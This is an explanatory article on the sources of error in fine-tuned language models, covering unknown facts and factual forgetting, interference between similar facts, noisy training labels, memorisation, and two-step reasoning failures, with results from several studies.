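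These estimates reproduce the overall accuracy of 43.5%. The paper also gives rounded shares for EntityQuestions (24%, 23%, 17% and 36%), which would put unknown facts at 61% of the errors. Either way, about three fifths of the errors were on facts that the pretrained model never produced in 170 attempts.

The categories are based on the model's own failures, so the circularity objection to difficulty scores applies here too. But the researchers assigned them before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning didn't create these errors. Showing that missing knowledge caused the errors would require adding the facts to the pretraining data and repeating the experiment, though it is hard to think of another explanation for most errors on arbitrary facts like birthplaces.

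For maybe known and weakly known facts, the model can produce the answer but often doesn't. A model fine-tuned only on highly known facts got 60.1% of the maybe known test questions right, while one fine-tuned only on maybe known facts got 69.9% right and did just as well on the highly known questions. Some of the first model's errors on maybe known facts therefore came from its fine-tuning data rather than a gap in its knowledge.

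The three-fifths figure applies to one model and one set of rather obscure questions. Within this test set, the model did not know the answers to half of the questions about where someone was born, compared with 5% of the questions about which country a place is in. A classifier for customer reviews needs very few facts of this kind, so missing facts should explain much less of its error.

### What happens when the model learns the new facts

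Fine-tuning a model until it learns facts it did not know can also cause errors on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by varying the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples the same.

Models fine-tuned on a larger share of unknown facts were less accurate, and the gap grew with longer training. But a dataset with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, which could also explain the lower accuracy. To test this, the models were fine-tuned again on each dataset with the unknown examples removed. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference, so they had neither helped nor hurt much. After 50 epochs, the models trained without them were clearly more accurate, so by then the unknown examples themselves had lowered accuracy.

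The delay occurs because the model learns unknown facts slowly. When early stopping ended training after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Without early stopping, it answered every training question correctly by epoch 50.

A regression on the results after each epoch summarises the pattern. Here "fitted" examples are training questions that the model answers correctly at that point, counted as a share of the whole fine-tuning set:

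test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known examples) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown examples)

Take a dataset that is half known and half unknown. Suppose that at early stopping the model has fitted 90% of the known examples and 10% of the unknown ones. The formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.45 − 8.3 × 0.05 = 39.8%. Once it has fitted everything, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 − 8.3 × 0.5 = 36.4%. The real accuracies for this dataset were 43.0% and 38.8%, so the formula is too low in both cases but gets the size of the drop about right. (It explains 86% of the variation in accuracy.)

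Training for too long on any data is unlikely to explain even part of the −8.3, although the model fits unknown facts late in training. On the filtered datasets that contained only known facts, accuracy hardly fell between early stopping and epoch 50.

Learning unknown facts, such as where an obscure place is located, also made the model slightly worse at answering other kinds of question, such as who founded a company. On seven question templates that never appeared in fine-tuning, the coefficients were +3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones.

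The largest losses came from fine-tuning on unknown facts only. The last column, an estimate from the size of each category, shows how much each one contributed to the change in overall accuracy:

| Test questions | Early stopping | 50 epochs | Contribution to the overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% | −9.4 points |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% | −4.2 points |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% | +1.0 points |
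| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% | +0.9 points |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% | −11.7 points |

The pretrained model answered every highly known question correctly in all ten prompts, but after fine-tuning it got 44% of them wrong. These errors therefore did not arise because the pretrained model lacked the facts. Gekhman and colleagues count them as hallucinations (plausible but false statements).

Few people would fine-tune for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. With the natural mix, 50 epochs lowered accuracy on highly known facts by only 2.5 points, from 98.0% to 95.5%, and overall accuracy by 1.7 points, from 43.5% to 41.8%. For this model and dataset, missing knowledge therefore caused many more errors than forgetting.

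### A control without unknown facts

The 2024 experiments used only PaLM 2-S. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated them with newer models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on highly known facts that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. Kaplan and colleagues call this drop factual forgetting. In a control run without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and finished at 95.8%.

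Two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ended up 11 to 12 points below their controls. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less well. On "maybe known" facts, the accuracy of the three models fell by 18 to 21 points.

Weakly known facts were an exception. Accuracy on them fell from about 15% before fine-tuning to 4 to 5% after training on highly known facts alone (the control), but was about 14% after training on the full mixture. This fits the 2024 results, in which accuracy on weakly known questions was 9.0% after training on highly known facts alone and 14.1% after training on the natural mix. Removing everything the model doesn't firmly know from the fine-tuning data can therefore reduce accuracy on weakly known facts.

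### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The model might learn a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer. It might run out of room to store facts. Or the new facts might interfere with old facts that it represents in a similar way.

Researchers compared two kinds of invented place names by teaching a model which country each place is in. Some names were city-like and made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but learning a million city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points.

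Both kinds of name should have used up similar amounts of storage, and both should have led to a habit of answering everything, so this result is good evidence against the first two explanations for the loss of known facts. The experiment tested only known facts, so a model might still pick up a habit of guessing about things it doesn't know.

The researchers then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each city-like name with random characters. They measured how close the pretrained model's representation of each name was to its representations of real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Forgetting increased steadily with similarity:

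| 10,000 new names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains why similarity should matter. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link between a vector for the subject (its key) and a vector for the answer. Learning a new fact then changes the scores for an old subject as follows:

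change in an answer's score = (push towards that answer) × (overlap between the two keys)

Suppose the model scores Italy 1.0 higher than Greece for Milan, and learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1.5. If the keys for Milan and Bergadena overlap by 0.8, Greece's score for Milan rises by 1.2, and the model puts Milan in Greece. If they overlap by only 0.1, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.15, and the model still puts Milan in Italy.

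The pushes from many new facts accumulate. In the full version of this model, forgetting increases with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. If we plug in the measured similarities, a million identifiers should cause more forgetting (at least 1,000,000 × 0.45² = 202,500) than 10,000 city-like names (at most 10,000), but they caused less (0 to 4 points, compared with 10.3). Much of the 0.45 may come from something that all names share and that does no harm. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative, and it does get the order of the four kinds of name right.

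Interference would also explain why the damage reported in 2024 was smaller on templates the model hadn't trained on, if questions about founders overlap less with questions about locations than with each other.

### Where in the network the damage occurs

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation and seem to store many facts. Researchers disagree about which kind of layer the new facts disrupt.

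*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data, they also began to make confident false statements about people they had never seen. Fine-tuning a model on new people made its knowledge of the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, while its attention patterns barely changed. A tiny network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to the feed-forward layers.

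*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also used invented biographies, but with existing models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. It found that learning new facts reduced the attention the model gave to the person's name in the question, and that larger reductions were associated with more errors.

Both could be right, since a change in the feed-forward layers also changes the input to later attention layers. Kaplan's results suggest that the damage starts in the feed-forward layers, because training only those layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model.

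The two studies are harder to reconcile on when forgetting happens. In Zucchet's experiments, the model lost the old facts before it had learned much about the new people, so early stopping would not have preserved them. Gekhman's model got 95.6% of highly known questions right at early stopping, even when all of its fine-tuning facts were unknown. Zucchet's main model had only 44 million parameters and was trained only on biographies, which may have made its knowledge easier to lose.

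Dang and colleagues also found that the overall share of new facts can be a misleading guide to the harm they do. Their biographies contained four types of fact, such as a person's university and year of birth. They replaced some of the known facts of one type with unknown ones, and either kept or removed the remaining known facts of that type. Removing them did far more harm, even when there were few unknown facts. A dataset of 95% known facts could therefore still do harm if the other 5% is the model's only training on one type of fact.

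### Ways to prevent the damage

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, and in the 2024 experiments it avoided most of the harm. It is harder to use when the fine-tuning data cover several tasks with different best stopping points. Removing the unknown examples also worked. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta did something similar for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

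Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". On the dataset that was half unknown, this had the following effect with early stopping:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

(The second row is calculated from the reported figures. The model answered 58.7% of the questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right.) The change removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also about a sixth of the right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8% after 50 epochs.

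None of these methods teaches the model the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues wanted a method that does, and tried self-distillation. They first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained on all the data, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from those of the copy:

total loss = ordinary training loss + (difference from the saved copy's probabilities)

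They compared this with several alternatives:

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | None | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, the model kept nearly all of its old knowledge and learned nearly all of the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but only because the model learned almost none of the new ones. (One appendix of the paper says this restriction isn't enough, but the results in the next appendix show that it is.) Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well than penalising changes to the output.

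The experiments also tested these methods on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, where facts are mixed with other content. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below its level before fine-tuning. Self-distillation left it 3.1 points above its level before fine-tuning, and the model followed instructions slightly better. The 15-point loss therefore probably overstates the loss from fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, which contain fewer new facts.

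Dang and colleagues found that adding only a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to people's names and substantially reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues mixed old biographies into the new data throughout fine-tuning, which helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that up to 90% of the parameter updates from fine-tuning did not improve the knowledge of five Llama models. Undoing such updates could improve the models' answers, depending on the data. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on only 240.

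### Long answers

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended this work to long answers, which mix known and unknown claims. They took 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers, and split each answer into individual claims. For each factual claim, another language model wrote five questions, and the pretrained model (Qwen3-4B) answered each one twice. The claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the factual claims passed, and the researchers rewrote the answers without those that failed.

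They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten ones, and asked each for biographies of 500 people:

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims supported by Wikipedia | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Unsupported claims (estimate) | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of claims supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The total number of unsupported claims fell by almost 80%, but the number of supported claims fell by half. Much of the improvement came from the second model refusing to write about people it knew little about. The biographies each model did write averaged about ten supported claims, while the average number of unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. These averages don't cover the same people, because the second model skipped many of the obscure ones.

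The refusals suggest that models do learn a habit of answering everything, though this doesn't explain why they forget known facts. The original answers taught the model to write a full biography of anyone, while the rewritten ones taught it that it could sometimes decline. Becker and colleagues also report that changing only the share of known claims in otherwise identical training data had the same effect on false statements.

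### Training examples that stay unlearned

A fine-tuned model can fail even on its training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, call this incomplete learning and report that an average of 15.3% (± 2.1) of the examples in ten datasets remained unlearned after fine-tuning. The model has seen all of these questions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the errors.

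To detect unlearned examples, the researchers turned each example into a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option and plausible wrong answers as the others. The fine-tuned model answered each question five times. An example counted as unlearned if the model was right less than 20% of the time, which with five attempts means it was wrong every time.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts, so the rule mostly catches examples on which the model consistently picks a wrong option. Second, the model trained on written answers, not multiple-choice questions, so it might be able to write the right answer and still pick the wrong option, in which case the change of format is itself a distribution shift. Asking the original questions as well would have shown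 how often this happened.

Xue and colleagues propose five causes, each with its own diagnostic signs and remedy:

| Cause | Signs | Remedy | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretrained model lacks the knowledge | It can't answer the question before fine-tuning | More pretraining, on documents about the missing facts | 9.4 to 14.1 points |
| The training answer contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | It confidently gives another answer before fine-tuning | More pretraining, on documents that support the right answer | 1.6 to 2.8 points |
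| Training answers contradict each other | Very similar questions have different answers | Remove wrong answers and keep other conflicting examples in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 points |
| Later training data overwrite earlier data | Accuracy on a dataset depends on its place in the order | Shuffle the data and repeat examples from datasets whose accuracy drops | 1.2 to 1.5 points |
| Too little training | Accuracy is still rising when training ends | Add epochs until accuracy on a validation set stops rising | 1.8 to 1.9 points |

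For the first cause, they collected about 20 documents on each missing subject and mixed them with four times as much general text. They trained the model on this mixture before fine-tuning it again. The gains in the table come from the paper's main text. An appendix reports smaller gains, of 7.9 to 8.7 points, with no explanation for the difference.

### Whether the remedies identify the causes

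Xue and colleagues treat the remedies as causal tests. If adding knowledge raises accuracy, they infer that missing knowledge was a cause of the failures. The gains suggest that each problem exists, but they don't show how many of the unlearned examples each problem explains.

A remedy can help for reasons other than fixing the suspected cause. Extra medical documents may improve a model's answers to many medical questions, including ones it would have learned anyway. The researchers compared extra pretraining with longer fine-tuning, and fine-tuning for ten epochs instead of two added only 1.0 to 1.4 points. A better comparison would be with extra pretraining on the same amount of medical text about other subjects. The first two causes also have nearly the same remedy, so we can't tell from a gain which one was responsible.

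The comparison with longer fine-tuning is also weaker than it looks. Xue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can't fill gaps in a model's knowledge. But Gekhman's model had also learned few of its unknown facts after 5 to 10 epochs, and it had learned all of them by epoch 50. Missing knowledge may therefore slow learning down without preventing it, which would make the first cause partly a case of the fifth. (Training for that long would of course risk damaging other facts.)

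A more direct test would be to add documents containing the missing background knowledge for a random half of the examples where the model seems to lack it, and then fine-tune again. If the model learned many more examples in that half than in the other, the difference would show how many had failed because of missing knowledge.

An appendix does give a share for each cause:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
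| Missing knowledge | 18.7% |
| Conflict with pretraining | 13.2% |
| Conflict within the training data | 14.1% |
| Overwriting by later data | 17.4% |
| Too little training | 14.6% |

These add up to 78.0%, and the paper doesn't say what they are shares of. They can't be shares of all training examples, because only 15.3% of those were unlearned. If they are shares of the unlearned examples, 22% have no explanation, and missing knowledge accounts for about 2.9% of all training examples (18.7% of 15.3%). The researchers checked each example for one cause after another, so the shares also depend on the order of the tests. An example with both missing knowledge and contradictory labels could have been counted in either group.

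The first remedy also lowered scores on another model, OLMo2-7B, whose pretraining data are public. Xue and colleagues searched these data and found no match for 19.3% of the facts in their fine-tuning sets, and a contradiction for another 14.5%. They gave the model extra pretraining to fill the gaps. The appendix shows that scores fell on all six benchmarks, by 1.2% to 8.1%, although the main text describes the results as similar to those for the other models. The two largest drops were on the benchmarks with the most missing knowledge. These are general benchmarks, not the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have learned more of its training data and become worse at other things.

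## Wrong labels in the training data, and memorisation

Xue and colleagues proposed contradictory training answers as one cause of incomplete learning. Researchers can test the effect of wrong labels more directly by adding them on purpose. They take a dataset with good labels, change some of the training labels, and fine-tune one model on the original labels and another on the changed ones. The training inputs and test set are the same for both models, so if their accuracy differs by more than it would between random seeds, the wrong labels are the cause.

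### Random and systematic mistakes

The effect depends on which labels are wrong as well as on how many. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customers' messages into twelve topics, and 40 of its 100 training messages about logging in have the wrong label. The errors could follow several patterns:

| Kind of noise | Labels of the 100 login messages |
|---|---|
| Random (or uniform) | 60 "login", and 3 or 4 for each of the other eleven topics |
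| Class-dependent | 60 "login" and 40 "password", regardless of what the messages say |
| Input-dependent | All 40 messages that mention a locked account are "password", and the other 60 are "login" |

With random noise, "login" is by far the most common label for every sort of login message, so a model that learns the most common label will get new messages right. Class-dependent noise reduces the lead to 60 against 40, so in a small group of similar messages, the wrong label can be more common by chance. With input-dependent noise, the most common label for messages about locked accounts is wrong. A model that learns this pattern will repeat the mistake, and more data with the same mistakes won't help.

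Human mistakes are often input-dependent, because some inputs are more confusing than others. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real mistakes with simulated ones on named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and classifying them as people, organisations, locations or miscellaneous. It used 5,885 sentences from news articles, with one carefully corrected set of labels and six faulty sets for the same sentences. Each faulty set had two simulated counterparts, one with random errors and one that matched how often each class was mistaken for each of the others.

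They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on each set and tested it on correct labels. The model trained on correct labels had an F1 score of 94.0. This score combines the share of names that the model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Source of the faulty labels | Noise level | F1, real mistakes | F1, class-dependent noise | F1, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
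| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers (best available label) | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers (majority vote) | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Rules and other automatic sources | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5, a language model | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Random noise did surprisingly little harm. At the level of GPT-3.5's mistakes, it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while the real mistakes lowered it by 31.4. On average, the score with real mistakes was about 17 points lower than with random noise and 2.5 points lower than with class-dependent noise. The 2.5-point figure probably understates the difference, because the class-dependent sets contained slightly more wrong names than the sets with real mistakes.

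These experiments also show how much of a model's error comes from wrong training labels. When trained on GPT-3.5's labels, the model fell 37.4 points short of a perfect score, and 31.4 of those points (84%) would disappear with correct labels. When trained on the experts' labels, it fell 10.2 points short, and wrong labels account for 4.2 of those points (41%).

The models also made the same kinds of mistake as their annotators. Lists of known names are incomplete, so missed names made up 65% of the errors in the labels produced from them. Missed names made up the same share of errors for the model trained on those labels, compared with 14% for the model trained on correct labels. A similar match in another project would be good evidence that the model's errors come from its training labels.

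Newer language models write better labels, but their errors still lower the scores of models fine-tuned on them. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) fine-tuned smaller models on labels from recent language models. On four datasets, the fine-tuned model scored within about 3 points of the language model that had written its labels, and 9 to 17 points below the same model trained on correct labels. The best remedy depended on the type of error. In one set of labels, 64% of the errors were words labelled as names when they were not. Leaving suspicious labels of this kind out of training raised the score from 60.2 to 64.8.

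### How much noise fine-tuned language models tolerate

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares wrong labels with typing errors and grammatical errors in the training inputs. It tested three models on clean test sets. These are some of the scores for sentiment classification (accuracy) and question answering (F1):

| Model and task | Clean training data | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% typing errors | 40% grammatical errors |
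|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, sentiment | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, sentiment | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Qwen2-0.5B, questions | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, questions | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

Wrong labels did far more harm than errors in the inputs. Training on misspelt text and testing on clean text, a mild input shift, had almost no effect here.

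The individual Llama-2 scores are unreliable. With 30% wrong labels, the model did better on sentiment than with none (95.1) and much worse on questions (52.2) than with 40%. These reversals are probably due to chance, since there is no obvious reason why more wrong labels would help.

Earlier work found that methods such as LoRA tolerate wrong labels better than full fine-tuning, but the study found no such advantage for GPT-2. With 40% of the sentiment labels wrong, LoRA scored 73.9% and full fine-tuning 75.5%.

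Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared wrong labels with a shortage of labels. They used Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle it. The language model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the messages and their labels.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 69.4% |
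| 143 examples | 74.3% |
| 564 examples | 79.8% |
| 1,413 examples | 84.8% |
| 2,818 examples | 86.9% |
| 2,818 examples, 10% with random wrong labels | 86.7% |
| 2,818 examples, 20% with random wrong labels | 83.5% |
| 2,818 examples, 40% with random wrong labels | 78.1% |
| 2,818 examples, 20% with the most easily confused label | 79.4% |

When 20% of the labels were wrong, easily confused labels lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random ones. The model was then about as accurate as one trained on 564 correctly labelled examples. Yet about 2,270 of its training labels were still correct, and training on 2,108 correct labels alone gave an accuracy of 87.0%. The wrong labels therefore did harm beyond reducing the number of correct ones, and deleting those examples would probably have recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

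Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run. Khan and Misri also used clean models' results on the test set to choose the easily confused labels, which may exaggerate the harm. To estimate the effect of realistic noise, they used a second language model, which disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. If the training labels were wrong at that rate, they would account for between 0.1 and 1.3 points of error, at most a tenth of the 13.1 points that remained with the full dataset.

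### What a model learns first

When the wrong labels are random, a model usually learns the patterns in the correct labels first. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) gave the classic account of this for pretrained language models, based on BERT and named entity recognition. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* summarises their account as three phases of training: fitting, settling and memorisation.

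This is probably because many correctly labelled examples change the parameters in the same direction, while the changes from random errors largely cancel out. Once the model fits the correct examples, they cause little further change, and the wrong labels cause most of the remaining changes. Early stopping helps if it ends training before this happens.

*Reason to Rote* trained a small model on 40,000 addition problems, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model answered nearly all of those 5% correctly, even though it had only seen wrong answers to them. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them, but it still got nearly all new problems right, so early stopping would have made little difference to its accuracy on new problems. These results are for the first digit of the answer.

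The model still worked out the correct answers to the problems whose wrong labels it had memorised. At the third of its four layers, the researchers could read off the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10% of the time. At the last layer, they could read off the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised one about 100% of the time.

Small changes in individual neurons were enough to store the wrong answers. For example, 3536 + 4028 is 7564, but the training data listed the answer as 6108. One neuron was active for sums between 2000 and 4000 and between 7000 and 9000. After the model memorised the wrong answer, the neuron's activity on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the neurons' activity from before memorisation sharply weakened the memorised answers and barely affected answers to new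 problems.

Recalling the memorised answers depended on the general method for solving the puzzles. A typical relational puzzle asks who the crush of Adam's mentor is. When the researchers erased the mentor from the model's internal representation, the model got substantially worse at recalling memorised answers, even though a model could memorise a wrong answer without working out who the mentor is.

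These models were tiny and had no pretraining, and the errors were random and rare. The gap between learning the patterns and fitting the errors is smaller when the mistakes are real. Merdjanovska and colleagues fine-tuned models for 100 epochs and tracked how well their predictions matched the faulty labels and the correct ones. With simulated noise, the predictions at first matched the correct labels better, even though the models were trained on the faulty ones. With real mistakes, they matched the faulty labels better from the start.

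The paper calls this immediate memorisation, but some of it is probably ordinary learning of a wrong rule. If annotators keep labelling "Swiss" as a location, a model can learn that pattern without memorising any particular sentence.

This would explain why early stopping barely helped with real mistakes. These are the average scores over the six faulty sets of labels:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
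| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.4 |
| Stopping at the best epoch, judged on the clean test set | 75.1 |
| Best of six methods designed for noisy labels | 76.0 |
| Further fine-tuning on 100 correctly labelled sentences | 80.8 |
| Training only on the sentences without errors | 84.7 |
| Correct labels for all sentences | 94.0 |

In practice, nobody could stop at exactly the best epoch, because finding it requires the clean test set. Correcting 100 sentences takes little work and helped far more than any of the six special methods.

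### When memorising reduces errors

Memorisation can also prevent errors. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model must memorise some of its training labels to get close to the lowest possible error. He defined memorisation by leaving one example out:

memorisation of an example = P(model gives its label, trained with it) − P(model gives its label, trained without it)

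The probabilities are over the randomness of training. The same comparison on a test example measures influence:

influence on a test example = P(model is right on it, trained with the example) − P(model is right on it, trained without the example)

Here are two invented training photographs. One is the only ostrich in the training set, and the other is an ordinary cat with the label "truck":

| | Ostrich, labelled "bird" | Cat, labelled "truck" |
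|---|---|---|
| Model gives this label, trained with the photograph | 95% | 90% |
| Model gives this label, trained without it | 20% | 1% |
| Memorisation | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Influence on a new photograph of the same animal | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The model memorises both labels, but only the ostrich helps it label new photographs. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones both have high memorisation scores. We can distinguish them only by their influence on other examples.

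The argument for memorisation starts from the observation that many datasets have a long tail. A class such as "bird" contains a few common kinds of picture and a great many rare ones, some of which appear only once in the training data. If the model can't work out the label of such a picture from the other examples, it has to memorise it. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of once-only examples that the model gets wrong)

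Here τ is the average frequency in the whole population of a kind of input that appears exactly once in the training data. A model that does not learn from such an example will get that kind of input wrong whenever it comes up again.

Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of input and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. A model that learned none of these examples would have about 0.17 × 0.47 = 8 points more error, or roughly 7 if it guesses among ten classes and is sometimes right. The lowest possible error is about 15%, so a model that didn't memorise would have an error of about 22%, nearly a third of it from memorising too little.

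This also explains why it can be right to memorise a wrong label. If the only ostrich in the training data is labelled "deer", the model cannot detect the mistake. But if 50 other ostriches are labelled "bird", the model can infer the right label, and memorising the wrong one may do harm.

Some evidence that memorisation improves accuracy comes from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the effect of any single example, which prevents memorisation. Feldman cites accuracies of 98% and 82.7% for privately trained models on two datasets of digits, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for ordinary training. Private training can reduce accuracy in other ways, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference. In a 2020 follow-up paper, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used estimates of influence to look for the long tail in trained networks. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in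 NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to fine-tuning, because the argument assumes that a model can't predict the label of a rare input without having seen it in the training data. A pretrained model may already recognise an ostrich, in which case it doesn't need to memorise the one in its fine-tuning set. The argument should apply best to arbitrary facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining.

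### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

A model can also memorise correct information without being able to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, few of which the models already knew. For example, they trained the models on the facts that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

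The models recalled 97% to 100% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions, so neither wrong labels nor missing knowledge can explain the failures.

Two-step questions never appeared in the training data, so this is also an input shift. But the unfamiliar form of the questions alone doesn't explain the result, because the models had also never seen questions about what two things have in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs, and they got 77% to 98% of these right. The model has already memorised the answer to such a question for each drug separately.

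Dai and colleagues suspected that the model stores the new facts in layers where its reasoning can't use them. To test this, they copied the model's internal representation of the first item in the question (here, "embryo") from one layer to another while the model was answering. This adds no new information. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical two-step questions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
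|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.4% |
| Copying the representation from an unrelated fact | 19.4% |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 39.0% |
| Copying the right representation to the best layer | 50.4% |

The most effective copies went from early or late layers into the middle ones. The 50.4% is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best layers after seeing which ones worked. Reasoning step by step gave much of the same improvement without changing the model's internals, so models that write out their reasoning may suffer less from this problem.

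Longer training often doesn't fix it. Once the model recalls the facts perfectly, the training error is close to zero and the parameters hardly change. Dai and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the representation in a middle layer towards the one in a later layer. This nearly doubled two Qwen models' accuracy on two-step questions and raised two Llama models' accuracy by about 20% in relative terms.

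The models in *Reason to Rote* had no such trouble combining facts, but they had trained on 6,400 two-step questions. Including some questions of this kind in the training data may therefore be a simpler remedy, though neither paper tests this on the models that failed.

### Wrong labels and distribution shift

Memorising wrong labels can do more harm after a distribution shift than before it. On many datasets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong training labels can reverse this relationship.

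They fine-tuned more than 400 pretrained image classifiers to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images. In the training data, the region of the world was a clue to the label, and in the shifted test set it wasn't. They compared three groups of models:

| Training labels | Fit to the training data | Models with higher in-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Perfect | Did better after the shift |
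| 50% noise | Perfect | Did worse after the shift |
| 50% noise | Imperfect, for example because of early stopping | Did better after the shift, but the link was weaker |

The reversal therefore required both wrong labels and memorisation of them. The misleading clue wasn't enough by itself.

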